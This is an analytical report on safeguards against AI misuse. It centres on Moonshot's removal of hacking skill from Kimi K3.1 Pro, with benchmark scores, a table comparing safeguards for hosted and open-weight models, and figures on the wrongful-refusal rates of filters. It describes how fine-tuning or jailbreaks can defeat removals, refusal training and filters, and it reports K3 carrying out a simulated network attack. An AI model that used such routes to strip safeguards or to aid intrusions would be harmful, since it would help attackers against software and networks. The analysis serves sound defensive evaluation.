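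Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it cancelled only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added to the score, about a sixth. An attacker who switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro still gets a model that solves more than twice as many tasks.

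K3 was already a concern at 33 per cent. Its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work when the British and American government testing institutes examined it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it initial access.

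The modest effect has at least two plausible causes. First, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the new model almost matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Second, the blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal presumably did not erase whatever K3 had already learned.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than any existing model. The removal met that aim, since the released model scores below DeepSeek's and, according to Moonshot, remains behind the best closed models. But its value is limited, because an attacker who wants the strongest open model on this test can download DeepSeek's.

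The removal may also be reversible. Anthropic removed some training data to make Claude Opus 4.6 less dangerous in biology, and considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this by fine-tuning. The attacker would first have to steal Claude's weights, but could simply download Kimi's. A useful entry for Moonshot's safeguard would therefore include both the 81 per cent and the score after a determined attempt to retrain the model.

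### Why the entries do not transfer

Anthropic's best-tested safeguard, a filter on the developer's server, would not have protected Moonshot's release, because the filter has no effect once an attacker runs the model on a private computer. Account bans and identity checks fail for the same reason.

| Safeguard | Model that stays on the developer's servers | Model whose weights anyone can download |
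|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Lasts unless the developer allows harmful fine-tuning or loses the weights | Fine-tuning may restore it |
| Training to refuse | Vulnerable to jailbreaks | Vulnerable to jailbreaks, and a little fine-tuning can undo it |
| Filter on questions and answers | Covers every user without an exemption, and the developer can update it | Works only if whoever runs the model installs one |
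| Identity checks and bans | Apply to every account | No effect on someone running a private copy |

The right-hand column assumes that the attacker holds the weights, which isn't true of every deployment of an open model. If the retailer ran Kimi behind its own website, its customers could reach the model only through the retailer's server, so a filter there would work against them. Because the retailer would have access to the model's internal activity, it could also install a probe, which it couldn't do with a model it rents from Anthropic.

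A filter's wrongful refusal rate and running cost also depend on who uses it. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's traffic concerns biology and all its wrongful refusals fall on that traffic. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests, it wrongly refuses 5 per cent of biology requests. A drug company that asks only about biology would therefore see a refusal rate a hundred times the published figure. A first stage like OpenAI's would also lose most of its saving on that company's traffic, because it would send nearly all the requests to the expensive check.

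A figure measured on one model may not apply to another, even from the same company. The 0.05 per cent figure was measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked, because the new model was more dangerous and the filter had to cover more. Anyone who had entered 0.05 per cent under "Constitutional Classifiers" in a decision matrix would have badly misjudged the filter's effect on Fable 5's users.

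Developers also define the threat differently. Anthropic asks whether a model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, regardless of what other companies have released. Moonshot's standard is relative to the frontier, so it permits more dangerous models as rivals improve. An "acceptable" rating in the same cell could therefore mean different things at the two companies.

The definition of a successful attack is just as important. Anthropic's high-risk count leaves out a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to five of the eight questions, which is reasonable if building a weapon takes months of advice. The jailbreak row in the retailer's matrix concerns an offensive reply under the company's name, and one such reply is enough to cause harm. A filter could therefore do very well on Anthropic's measure and still let through a jailbreak that publicly embarrasses the retailer.
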